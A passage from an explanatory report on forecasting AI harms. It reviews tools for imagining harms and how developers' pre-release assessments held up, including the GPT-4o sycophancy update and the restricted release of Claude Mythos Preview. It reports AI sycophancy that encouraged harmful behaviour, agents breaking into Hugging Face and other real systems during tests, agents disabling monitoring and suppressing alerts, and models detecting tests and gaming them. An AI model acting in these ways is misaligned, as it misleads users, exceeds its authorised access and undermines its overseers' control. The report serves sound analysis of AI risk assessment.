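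Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They gave 178 people a university's plan for a swine flu epidemic. Some carried out a premortem, while others wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did none of these. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than any of the alternatives. Lower confidence is useful if people had been overconfident. But nobody put the plan into practice, so the experiment can't show whether they found the faults that mattered.

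### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Vivid stories can also make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had specialists on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios of how each country might change or stay the same. Afterwards they overestimated the chances of too many outcomes, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory. They were normally the better forecasters, but they could find something believable in almost every story.

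An invented example shows how this happens. A forecaster sees a 30% chance that somebody will seriously misuse a new voice-copying tool within two years, and a 70% chance that nobody will. The forecaster then writes a story about each way the first serious case might arise, and finds all three fairly convincing:

| First serious misuse | Chance |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 20% |
| A fake political recording | 15% |
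| Harassment | 10% |
| None within two years | 70% |
| Total | 115% |

The forecaster first gave misuse as a whole a 30% chance, but the three kinds of misuse now add up to 45%. Dividing every figure by 1.15 brings the total back to 100% but leaves the chance of misuse at 39%. The extra nine points came from writing stories, without any new evidence about the tool.

The higher figure could still be more accurate if the forecaster had forgotten about harassment. Stories help people think of possibilities they had neglected, which is what Mitchell and her colleagues measured, but they are a poor guide to how likely those possibilities are. A forecaster who writes down an overall probability before starting on the stories can at least see how much the stories changed it, and ask whether the change came from a danger they had forgotten or one that was merely vivid.

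### A catalogue of past harms

Many of the computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed wanted examples of past mistakes. *Blip* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that supplies such examples. The site uses language models to search technology magazines for undesirable consequences of technology, and shows each one as a short summary that users can filter by subject. The team checked 50 summaries against the original articles and found 42 accurate.

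Nine researchers who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality tried Blip. Each listed undesirable consequences of technology in their own field in three rounds of up to 15 minutes. On average, they listed 6.11 from memory, then another 3.88 by searching online, and then another 7.00 using Blip. They spent longer on Blip than on searching, but found new consequences faster with it, at about 0.7 a minute compared with 0.5.

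Participants also considered a wider range of problems when they used Blip. One participant, who had written more than five papers on social media and mental health, listed mostly health problems, both from memory and after searching online. With Blip, the same person added problems involving privacy, the economy, bots and freedom of speech.

Everyone completed the rounds in the same order. This probably made it harder for Blip to help, since participants had already used up the obvious answers, but they had also had about 15 minutes of practice. The larger problem is that Pang and colleagues counted any realistic consequence, including those that had already happened, so a participant could do well without any foresight by copying from the website.

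A reminder can still help. An entry about DeepNude could have prompted Ho and colleagues to mention sexualised images in their 2020 statement on diffusion models, though it would have come too late for the researchers who invented pix2pix.

Six doctoral students then used Blip to look for consequences relevant to their own projects. They saved an average of 7.67 articles in 13 minutes. One student, whose project adapted a model to each user's preferences, had not expected this to have any consequences until reading an article about the problem of too much personalisation. All six thought Blip would be useful to others in their area, but only four thought it useful for their own project, and only three said they would use it again. Some said that dealing with social consequences was not their job.

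### Harms suggested by AI

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that runs while someone writes instructions for a language model. It compares the instructions with reports in the AI Incident Database and displays a warning if many of the reports are similar. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the finished product, whom it might affect and how it might hurt them. Users can edit these suggestions or add their own.

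The experiment involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. They first listed possible harms from an AI email summariser, without help. They then examined a program for detecting toxic text, using Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on harms with a published list of harm types. Participants were assigned to these three groups of 14 at random, apart from some allowance for their schedules. Finally, everyone listed possible harms from an article summariser, again without help.

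People who used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who used the simpler version named 3.00 more, and the group with the written guide named 0.14 fewer. Practice alone can't explain the gains, because the written-guide group had as much practice as the others. The Farsight experiment is therefore better evidence than the Blip study or the "sticky stories" experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which the stories always came second.

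The tools also changed how people looked for harms. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from a user and a situation, such as a student who hands in the summary as homework. Farsight had the strongest effect on whether they considered people who never use the product and harms that lead to further harms.

It is much less clear whether the additional harms were worth knowing about. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, judged how likely and how severe the harms were, without knowing which tool had produced them. The tools made no significant difference to either rating. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such noisy ratings could easily hide a real improvement or decline.

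Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a harm. One possible harm Farsight generated was that students who do not use an AI mathematics tutor might feel left behind. Some participants thought this important, while others objected to blaming a product for what happens when people don't use it. Several also found the exercise upsetting because the tool offered no remedies. One warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", so worrying about these harms might take effort away from something more useful.

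*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a more systematic way to anticipate harms. The method pairs each group of people with each way an AI system might go wrong, and turns every pair into a short, unfinished story. Paid online workers and a language model then complete the stories with possible harms. This produced 4,113 harms for five AI systems, and the workers and the model together gave a more varied set than either did alone.

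Nine professionals who work on responsible AI looked at the results and found harms and affected groups they believed they would have missed. They also worried that the method replaces the difficulty of imagining harms with the difficulty of reviewing them. The worry seems justified, since 4,113 harms is about 820 per system, which would take nearly 14 hours to review at one minute each.

### A template for research interns

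A written form is cheaper than any of these tools and easier for an employer to require. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, developed such a form with 25 company researchers and 16 specialists. Its 16 questions cover the project, the people it might affect, and harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and ordinary use. They also cover how likely, how large and how soon each harm might be, which the NeurIPS impact statements seldom mentioned.

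Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company each had a week to complete the form for a real project. On average, they spent 81 minutes and wrote about 800 words, while the NeurIPS statements of 2020 averaged 169 words. Some of the difference is to be expected, because the form covers more ground than those statements did. The quickest intern, who worked on reinforcement learning theory, spent 25 minutes, wrote 147 words and found most of the questions on impact irrelevant.

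The interns rated the form 4.07 out of 5 for helping them identify negative effects and 3.67 for helping them prepare remedies. One intern was developing technology for blind people and had assumed it could do no harm. After filling in the form, the intern identified some unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

All 15 said they would recommend the form to other researchers, but eight were neutral or negative about using it again themselves. Blip's users showed a similar gap between what they thought good for others and what they wanted for themselves. One intern said the form was probably too long to complete voluntarily, but that a meeting about the answers would be enough incentive.

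There was no comparison group, so it is unknown whether an hour's conversation with a colleague would have worked as well. The results are the interns' own opinions of the form, and nobody judged whether their answers were accurate. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) tried three existing forms in a classroom, where each team of students assessed one of two imaginary video chatbots. It found the forms promising for prompting people to imagine harms, but the students' predictions could not be checked because the products did not exist.

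### Plausible suggestions

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) took 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles and asked four language models for one negative impact of each technology. Two were general instruction-following models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The other two had been trained further on tens of thousands of examples of harm from the news.

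GPT-4 always produced a negative impact, and 99% of its answers earned the top rating for plausibility. However, the standard was lenient. None of the 1,934 negative impacts that the four models produced received the lowest rating, and even the suggestion that somebody might misuse a brain implant for mind control counted as somewhat plausible.

GPT-4's answers were also less varied than the impacts in the news sample. Economic harms made up 25% of its answers but 10% of the sample, while problems of AI governance made up under 1% of its answers and 7% of the sample. None of its answers mentioned the safety of autonomous systems or the difficulty of detecting AI-made content. The models with extra training covered every category, but between 9% and 15% of their answers were not negative impacts.

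These gaps are less serious than they look. The two categories GPT-4 missed accounted for only about 16 of the 514 news examples. Allaham and Diakopoulos also asked for a single impact each time, which makes a model more likely to give the most obvious one. Asking for ten might produce a much wider range. Many news articles describe harms that people only fear, so the news is not a record of what went wrong.

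In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that matches a new AI product with past incidents it might repeat. For an email marketing tool, for example, it selected a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing messages. Tang and colleagues trained the system on products and incidents up to October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from the following 20 months. For 128 of the 150 (85%), the language model GPT-4o rated the system's top suggestion above that of a simpler text-matching program.

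GPT-4o judged which past incident was more relevant to the product. It did not check whether the product went on to cause harm. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, so the system had learned to choose incidents that GPT-4o would rate highly. This is less worrying because a person's choices matched GPT-4o's in 43 of 50 comparisons from an earlier round.

Tang and colleagues also had 21 people draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and revise the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and confidence. The study had no control group, so the higher ratings could have come from having a second attempt alone.

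The collection behind RiskLens contains 755 products and 1,688 incidents added after October 2024. Researchers could use it to check whether products that received serious warnings were more likely to appear in later incidents, which would be a real test of foresight. The test might require many more than 755 products, because few small products ever make the news.

### Agents and people on the same wheel

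The fullest comparison between people and AI comes from Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They were interested in systemic risks, meaning harms that spread widely through society, and chose four uses of AI at different stages of development:

- a chatbot companion for lonely people, which is already in wide use
- a soft toy that answers children's questions, which companies were testing in homes
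- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, which existed in small trials
- an app that matches people who want to die with assisted-dying services, which was only an idea

Six AI agents, all copies of GPT-4.1 mini, worked through a Futures Wheel for each use. Each had a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". In a trial run without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks rather than benefits. The team ran the whole procedure 30 times for each use and used another model to remove duplicates.

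For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise individually on a similar screen. Of these, 18 experts and 18 laypeople could ask an AI model for suggestions. Another 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing their source. Of these raters, 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated those from people. The table gives the range across the uses.

| Who named the risks | Risks per use | Share rated systemic |
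|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 25–32 | 84–100% |
| Experts alone | 7–17 | 12–100% |
| Laypeople alone | 14–20 | 43–50% |
| People with AI help | 13–32 | 24–63% |

Experts working alone reached 100% only for the assisted-dying app, where they named just seven risks. The raters generally thought the risks people named were less original than those the agents named, but more likely and more severe.

The agents' advantage comes partly from their wording. The risks they described often include terms such as "globally", "at scale" and "widespread", which match the definition of systemic risk the raters were given. One griefbot risk was that courts around the world would be overloaded with lawsuits about AI avatars. Adding "around the world" makes a risk sound more systemic, but also makes it less likely to happen.

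One of the agents' risks was a chain of consequences in which AI toys would weaken young people's critical thinking, which would reduce innovation and weaken democracy. Each added step makes the whole chain less likely, yet raters gave the agents' toy risks an average likelihood of 3.84 out of 5. The raters may have considered only the first step, or the detail may have made the chain more convincing, as it did for Tetlock's experts.

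Different people rated the two sets of risks, so some of the difference in likelihood could come from the raters. Seven senior specialists, however, rated both sets. They considered about 75% of the agents' risks systemic, compared with 93% for the larger group. They dismissed some as applying to any AI system, and doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse.

These specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. Others mentioned children's grief when a company discontinues a toy, and a grey market in drugs for assisted dying. These risks are more specific than most of the agents' and easier to act on. A toy company could decide in advance how to handle a report of abuse, but it can do little about a general decline in critical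 thinking.

Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents are best used to list a wide range of harms and people to judge them. The specialists partly agreed, since several found it easier to start from the agents' list than from a blank page. But the agents named no environmental harms for any of the four uses, while both specialists who considered the toy pointed out that it could add to electronic waste.

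Fröhling and colleagues also make conflicting claims about originality. They write that the agents found risks nobody had categorised before, but later concede that language models rearrange what people have already anticipated. The ratings fit the second claim better, because even the griefbot risks, the most novel of the four sets, averaged only 2.99 out of 5 for novelty. Some tools deliberately limit originality. The one in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) instructs its model to put every new risk into one of six existing categories.

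### Longer lists and correct ones

Tetlock could show experts' mistakes without waiting for the outcomes, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. A list of harms can't be checked this way. The studies of computing tools counted the harms people listed, had someone rate them, or asked people whether they felt better prepared. None of them tracked which of the listed harms occurred.

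A longer list of predicted harms could be much better or hardly better, depending on how many of the harms later occur. Suppose a researcher working alone names six harms, and three occur. With a tool, the researcher names 13, and four occur. A study that counted only the harms named would show a gain of more than 100%, although the researcher had foreseen just one more real harm and added six false alarms. The measured gain would be the same if nine of the 13 had occurred, but the tool would then be very useful.

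A direct test would not be very expensive. An AI conference could offer such a tool to a random half of 400 volunteers and ask all of them to list harms their own projects might cause, each with a date and a probability. Independent checkers who did not know who had used the tool could score the lists after two years and again after five. Most projects would probably cause no recorded harm, so even 400 volunteers might be too few to detect a modest benefit. The volunteers would also need to name harms that somebody could recognise if they happened.

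The existing lists of predicted harms would often be too vague to check. Fröhling and colleagues have published theirs, and chatbot companions are already common enough to start checking the predictions about them. But one risk the agents listed for chatbot companions is that "societal inequalities deepen significantly", without a date, country or measure of inequality.

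## How AI developers' assessments of their own models have held up

A company that builds an AI model can test it before anyone outside the company uses it, so it doesn't have to imagine what the model could do as much as a researcher with an unfinished idea does. These tests are the core of safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

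### From a list of risks to a release

Companies organise the work differently, but an assessment usually involves five steps. The table illustrates them with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The examples come from the model's system card, a long report on its abilities and risks that Anthropic published with it.

| Step | Example | What it needs |
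|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Chemical and biological weapons | Foresight |
| Describe how harm could come about | Someone with a science degree uses the model to make a known weapon | Foresight |
| Test what the model can do | Biologists write a laboratory protocol with its help | Measurement |
| Compare the results with a threshold | Fewer than 1.8 critical mistakes per protocol would be a warning sign | Measurement, once someone has set the threshold |
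| Decide whether and how to release the model | Only selected partners receive it | Foresight about users and safeguards |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature" and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. Good tests can't make up for this, because a company is unlikely to test for a danger it hasn't listed.

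In the protocol test, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons up to 16 hours to write instructions for producing a known virus. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, while the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, made 6.6. Mythos Preview was more helpful than Opus 4.6 but still well short of the warning sign.

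Anthropic could count the mistakes in a protocol, but it had to judge that one with as few as 1.8 mistakes (10% of 18) would be worrying. The company also points out that even a perfect protocol would leave a lot of difficult laboratory work.

Thresholds written in words leave more room for interpretation. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help" teams with some expertise and resources cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. The company admits that Mythos Preview and many other models already meet a very literal reading of this threshold, because they make such teams more productive in general. It took the threshold to mean something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it. That interpretation is sensible and resembles the wording of an earlier version of Anthropic's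 rules, but the company explained it in the same document as the test results, not beforehand.

### When tests stop being informative

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become harder to test models reliably before release. Models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to their behaviour in use. They also exploit loopholes in tests, so a high score doesn't always reflect the skill the test is meant to measure.

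Some tests have become too easy. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, but the earlier Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91. A test that every new model passes can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore relied more on trends in performance and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

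The same difficulty affected Anthropic's judgement on automated research. One of its thresholds is reached when a model could compress two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, which might have meant that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. The company attributed the faster improvement to other causes and concluded that the model was below the threshold, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

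When tests are inconclusive, a company has to choose between the risk of adding unnecessary safeguards and the risk of omitting necessary ones. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty was a reason for precaution, not a prediction, so it can't be judged right or wrong. The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory gives some reason to think the danger was smaller than people feared, but the companies had to decide without its results.

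### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The company expected it to be a fairly subtle change and did not announce it in advance. But the new version was so sycophantic that it endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users' complaints and an exchange in which ChatGPT celebrated the hunger of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

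By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how a sycophantic model update passed the company's review. Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, had expert staff talk to it, checked it for safety, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated results looked good and the users liked it. Some of the experts said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI decided that their impressions did not outweigh the automated results and the users' response.

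None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but neither subject was part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The GPT-3 paper had left the same gap five years earlier.

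The trial with users was also badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and believes this helped make the model more agreeable. It then judged the model partly by whether people liked it. If users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one 55% of the time, the flattering version would almost certainly win a trial with 1,000 users, and adding more users would make that mistake more likely.

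OpenAI later wrote that the experts' impressions had been "hinting at something important". That may be true, but hindsight makes such hints look clearer than they were. The experts had mostly worried about tone and style, and did not predict that the model would encourage harmful behaviour. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they doubted most of those too, their doubts were a poor guide to which updates would turn out badly.

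OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. It also acknowledged that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a change that no test of the model could have revealed. Sycophancy is more dangerous when someone asks about stopping medication than when they ask about a business plan.

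### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic identified the main danger from Mythos Preview before releasing it. The company had found that the model could discover flaws in software and write exploits, which are working methods of attacking a system through a flaw. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

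*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement from a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", to show how quickly models' capabilities had changed. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times.

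The earlier statement accurately described Opus 4.6 and was not a forecast about its successor. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. Outsiders who took the statement as a guide to the near future would have been reassured at the wrong time.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues say the skill "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, the kind of surprise that Ganguli and colleagues had described. Anthropic showed some foresight in handling the model internally. Because of early signs of the model's strength during training, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, to check that it would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The company had never held such a review before.

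Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern during internal testing was the model's ability to build complete attacks from individual flaws. They describe this as one of the main reasons for the cautious, restricted release.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. The card's summary of risks under the framework covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic tested for hacking and acted on the results, but the rules it had written in advance would have allowed a general release. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in September 2026 was closer to what a framework is supposed to achieve. OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for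 cybersecurity and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Was Anthropic right about Mythos?

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, assessed the model's ability to write exploits separately from its ability to find flaws.

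The evidence on exploits supports Anthropic's assessment. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported a step up, though in a field that was already improving rapidly.

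Somebody who had extended the trend would therefore have expected a model this good around November 2026. That forecast would have identified the right kind of ability but missed the date by more than half a year. It would still have been much more useful to a company planning its security budget than Anthropic's description of Opus 4.6.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so they may have found more because they were looking harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose volunteer maintainers had already used several other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very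 good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in judging how serious they were and making fewer mistakes.

It is much harder to say whether the restriction prevented any attacks. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is the closest equivalent to the comparison that Amazon and Kairos provided for face recognition, but it is a poor one. Epoch AI found that some critics had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, while other comparisons relied on tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. On the combined index, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend. Because GPT-5.5 was somewhat weaker, its uneventful launch does not show what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released generally.

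### Harm during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the website whose model cards Rao and colleagues studied. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring and staff had detected warning signs weeks earlier, but staff let the evaluation continue, and that the company later conceded it could have responded sooner.

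Testing a model can therefore cause harm before the company decides whether to release it. To design a safe test, developers have to anticipate what the model might do during it, which is partly what the test is supposed to find out. Anthropic had considered a related danger when it reviewed Mythos Preview before wide internal use. In the weeks after the break-in, however, both Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

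### The withheld findings

Anthropic and OpenAI also test whether their models can break cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. In July 2026 Anthropic published two results obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains, so publishing them carried little immediate risk.

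Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were restricting access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

After the July results, people had reason to expect that AI would find weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but they had no indication of when. The companies say they run these tests to learn what their models can do and to give defenders time. They deserve credit for looking, and for noticing the problem before anyone outside reported it. But outsiders can't check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the dates are among the details the companies have withheld.

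The companies forecast that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Brown and colleagues' similar assurance about GPT-3 soon proved partly wrong. The new claim may well be better founded, since it concerns specific mathematical weaknesses that the companies have studied with the government. But its accuracy depends partly on who else finds them, and two companies have already found them separately, as physicists in New York and Paris did with fission neutrons in 1939.

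Secrecy is useful if it lasts long enough for people to replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. If another group has a 5% chance of finding the weaknesses each month, the chance that it finds them in the seven months from December to June is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). Over three years, which may be a more realistic timeline for organisations with old equipment and few specialists, the chance is 84%.

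### Which assessments outsiders hear about

These cases can't give a success rate for developers' assessments, because there are only a few and the ones that became public aren't a random sample. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had changed, and the break-in at Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI. The companies themselves announced what they had found about Mythos Preview and cryptography. A danger that a company missed and no outsider noticed would not be on the list, nor would a staff warning that delayed a release for no good reason.

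The companies also decide which details to publish. OpenAI openly acknowledged overruling experts, but outsiders have only its description of what they said. In the Mythos case, Anthropic withheld descriptions of more than 99% of the flaws it had found because nobody had fixed them yet. It published coded fingerprints of some of the unpublished evidence so that people could later confirm that the company already had it in April. Such fingerprints are a good way to prove that a finding is genuine, but they can't show how many attacks the restriction prevented, because there is no record of attacks that never happened.

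### Foresight or measurement

Both apparent successes depended mainly on measurement. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after seeing it write exploits, and the two companies withheld their cryptographic findings after their models had made them. None of the companies had published a forecast that a particular model would reach that level by a particular date, but they recognised the danger soon after it appeared in a test and acted before releasing the model widely.

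It still took some foresight to decide that hacking and cryptography were worth testing. Those were fairly easy choices, since security specialists have worried about both for decades. Sycophancy was less obvious, and although OpenAI's staff had thought of it, they had no test for it that could stop the release. A company can measure a harm instead of predicting it in detail only if it has first predicted that this kind of harm is possible.

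Recognising a danger also does no good unless the people in charge act on it. Before both the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face break-in, somebody at OpenAI had noticed something wrong and the company carried on. Better forecasts would not necessarily have helped in either case. It might have helped to have a rule that work stops after a particular kind of warning until somebody has explained the warning, though such a rule would cause some unnecessary delays.

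The greatest weakness of measuring a model after it is built is that it gives little notice. Only six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, and by then software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer. A company can change its release plans in a day, but only a forecast made before the model exists can give everyone else enough time to repair software, buy equipment and train staff.

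The forecasts that developers do publish are seldom precise enough for others to plan with. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if companies release models carelessly. They do not say how long either period will last. In August 2026 the signatories of an open letter on AI and cyber defence predicted a growing number of increasingly complicated AI attacks "in the months ahead" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That forecast gives a rough date, but a hospital deciding whether to replace its computers this year or in three years would also need to know how many more attacks to expect, and on what kinds of system.

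## Whether to rely on developers' own assessments

### The case for relying on developers

The company that builds an AI model knows more about it than anyone else. Its staff have the training data, the earlier versions and the test results, and they can use the model for weeks before outsiders have heard of it. They also see how customers use their products. For example, OpenAI could tell that people had begun asking ChatGPT for much more personal advice, which an outside tester would have struggled to find out.

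Developers are often the first to notice a problem, as Anthropic and OpenAI were with weaknesses in cryptography. They can also act quickly. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, while the US government took more than 14 months to write its new policy on high-risk biology.

Some developers also publish findings that embarrass them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Outsiders would probably not have discovered this themselves.

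### The case against

Even a company that understands its model well has a financial interest in releasing it. Suppose a delay would cost the company $50 million in lost sales. Without the delay, the model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, of which the company expects to pay a tenth. The expected damage is $100 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But the company's share is only $10 million, so it would lose money by waiting, even if it had forecast the risk perfectly.

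Commercial interest can also affect which rules companies ask for. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft law from Anthropic put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. That is one commentator's opinion, and companies don't always ask for weaker rules. Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a request for stricter ones. However, strict rules can protect a large company from smaller rivals.

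People who build frontier models have often studied the same subjects and worked for the same few companies, so they may overlook the same dangers. In 2020, the GPT-3 paper concentrated on malicious users and missed emotional dependence. OpenAI's release tests had a similar gap in 2025, when they did not check for flattery. It is hard to say how much of this came from developers' similar backgrounds rather than commercial pressure, since a test for flattery might have held back a product that users liked.

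Developers also know little about many of the places where harm occurs. They can measure how well a model explains a laboratory procedure, but somebody has to watch novices in a laboratory to learn whether the explanation helps. Similarly, model cards seldom mentioned malicious use, which depends on people developers never meet.

A developer's measurement of what its model can do deserves more trust than its prediction of how people will use it or its decision that a risk is worth taking.

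### Not seeing and not saying

A company that overlooks a danger needs help from people who will look in different places. A workshop on imagining harms can't make a company publish what it already knows, so a company that keeps quiet about a danger needs a reason to speak, or an outsider needs the right to see its records. A fine for concealment could provide that reason, although it won't reveal a danger that nobody has noticed.

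California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In an earlier lawsuit about ChatGPT's effects on its users, Florida alleged that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

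These are allegations, and the gap between 27 and 80 does not prove that OpenAI hid anything important, since the other incidents may have been trivial. But outsiders can't check that without details of all the incidents, which California says OpenAI refused to provide.

Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason not to publish their methods for breaking cryptography, and they did tell the government. In such cases, telling someone who can act on the information matters more than telling the public.

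A company can also see a danger, discuss it and go ahead anyway, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. Written assessments may not prevent this. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a polished safety document may no longer show that the people deciding understand the risks, because AI may have written part of it and decision-makers increasingly work under time pressure. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the argument for safety, challenge it and revise it. They have worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested real decision-makers.

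### Audits with access to internal information

Most outside assessments of AI models rely on public information and products anyone can use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have access to much more, including the model's internals, details of its training, records of the company's decisions and interviews with staff. They also want auditors to choose their own tests instead of checking the ones the company selected.

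Such audits are well suited to finding dangers a company has kept quiet about, because auditors can compare its public statements with its records. They can also reveal dangers it has overlooked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the risks from deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor examining these risks in early 2025 might have asked why OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could stop a release.

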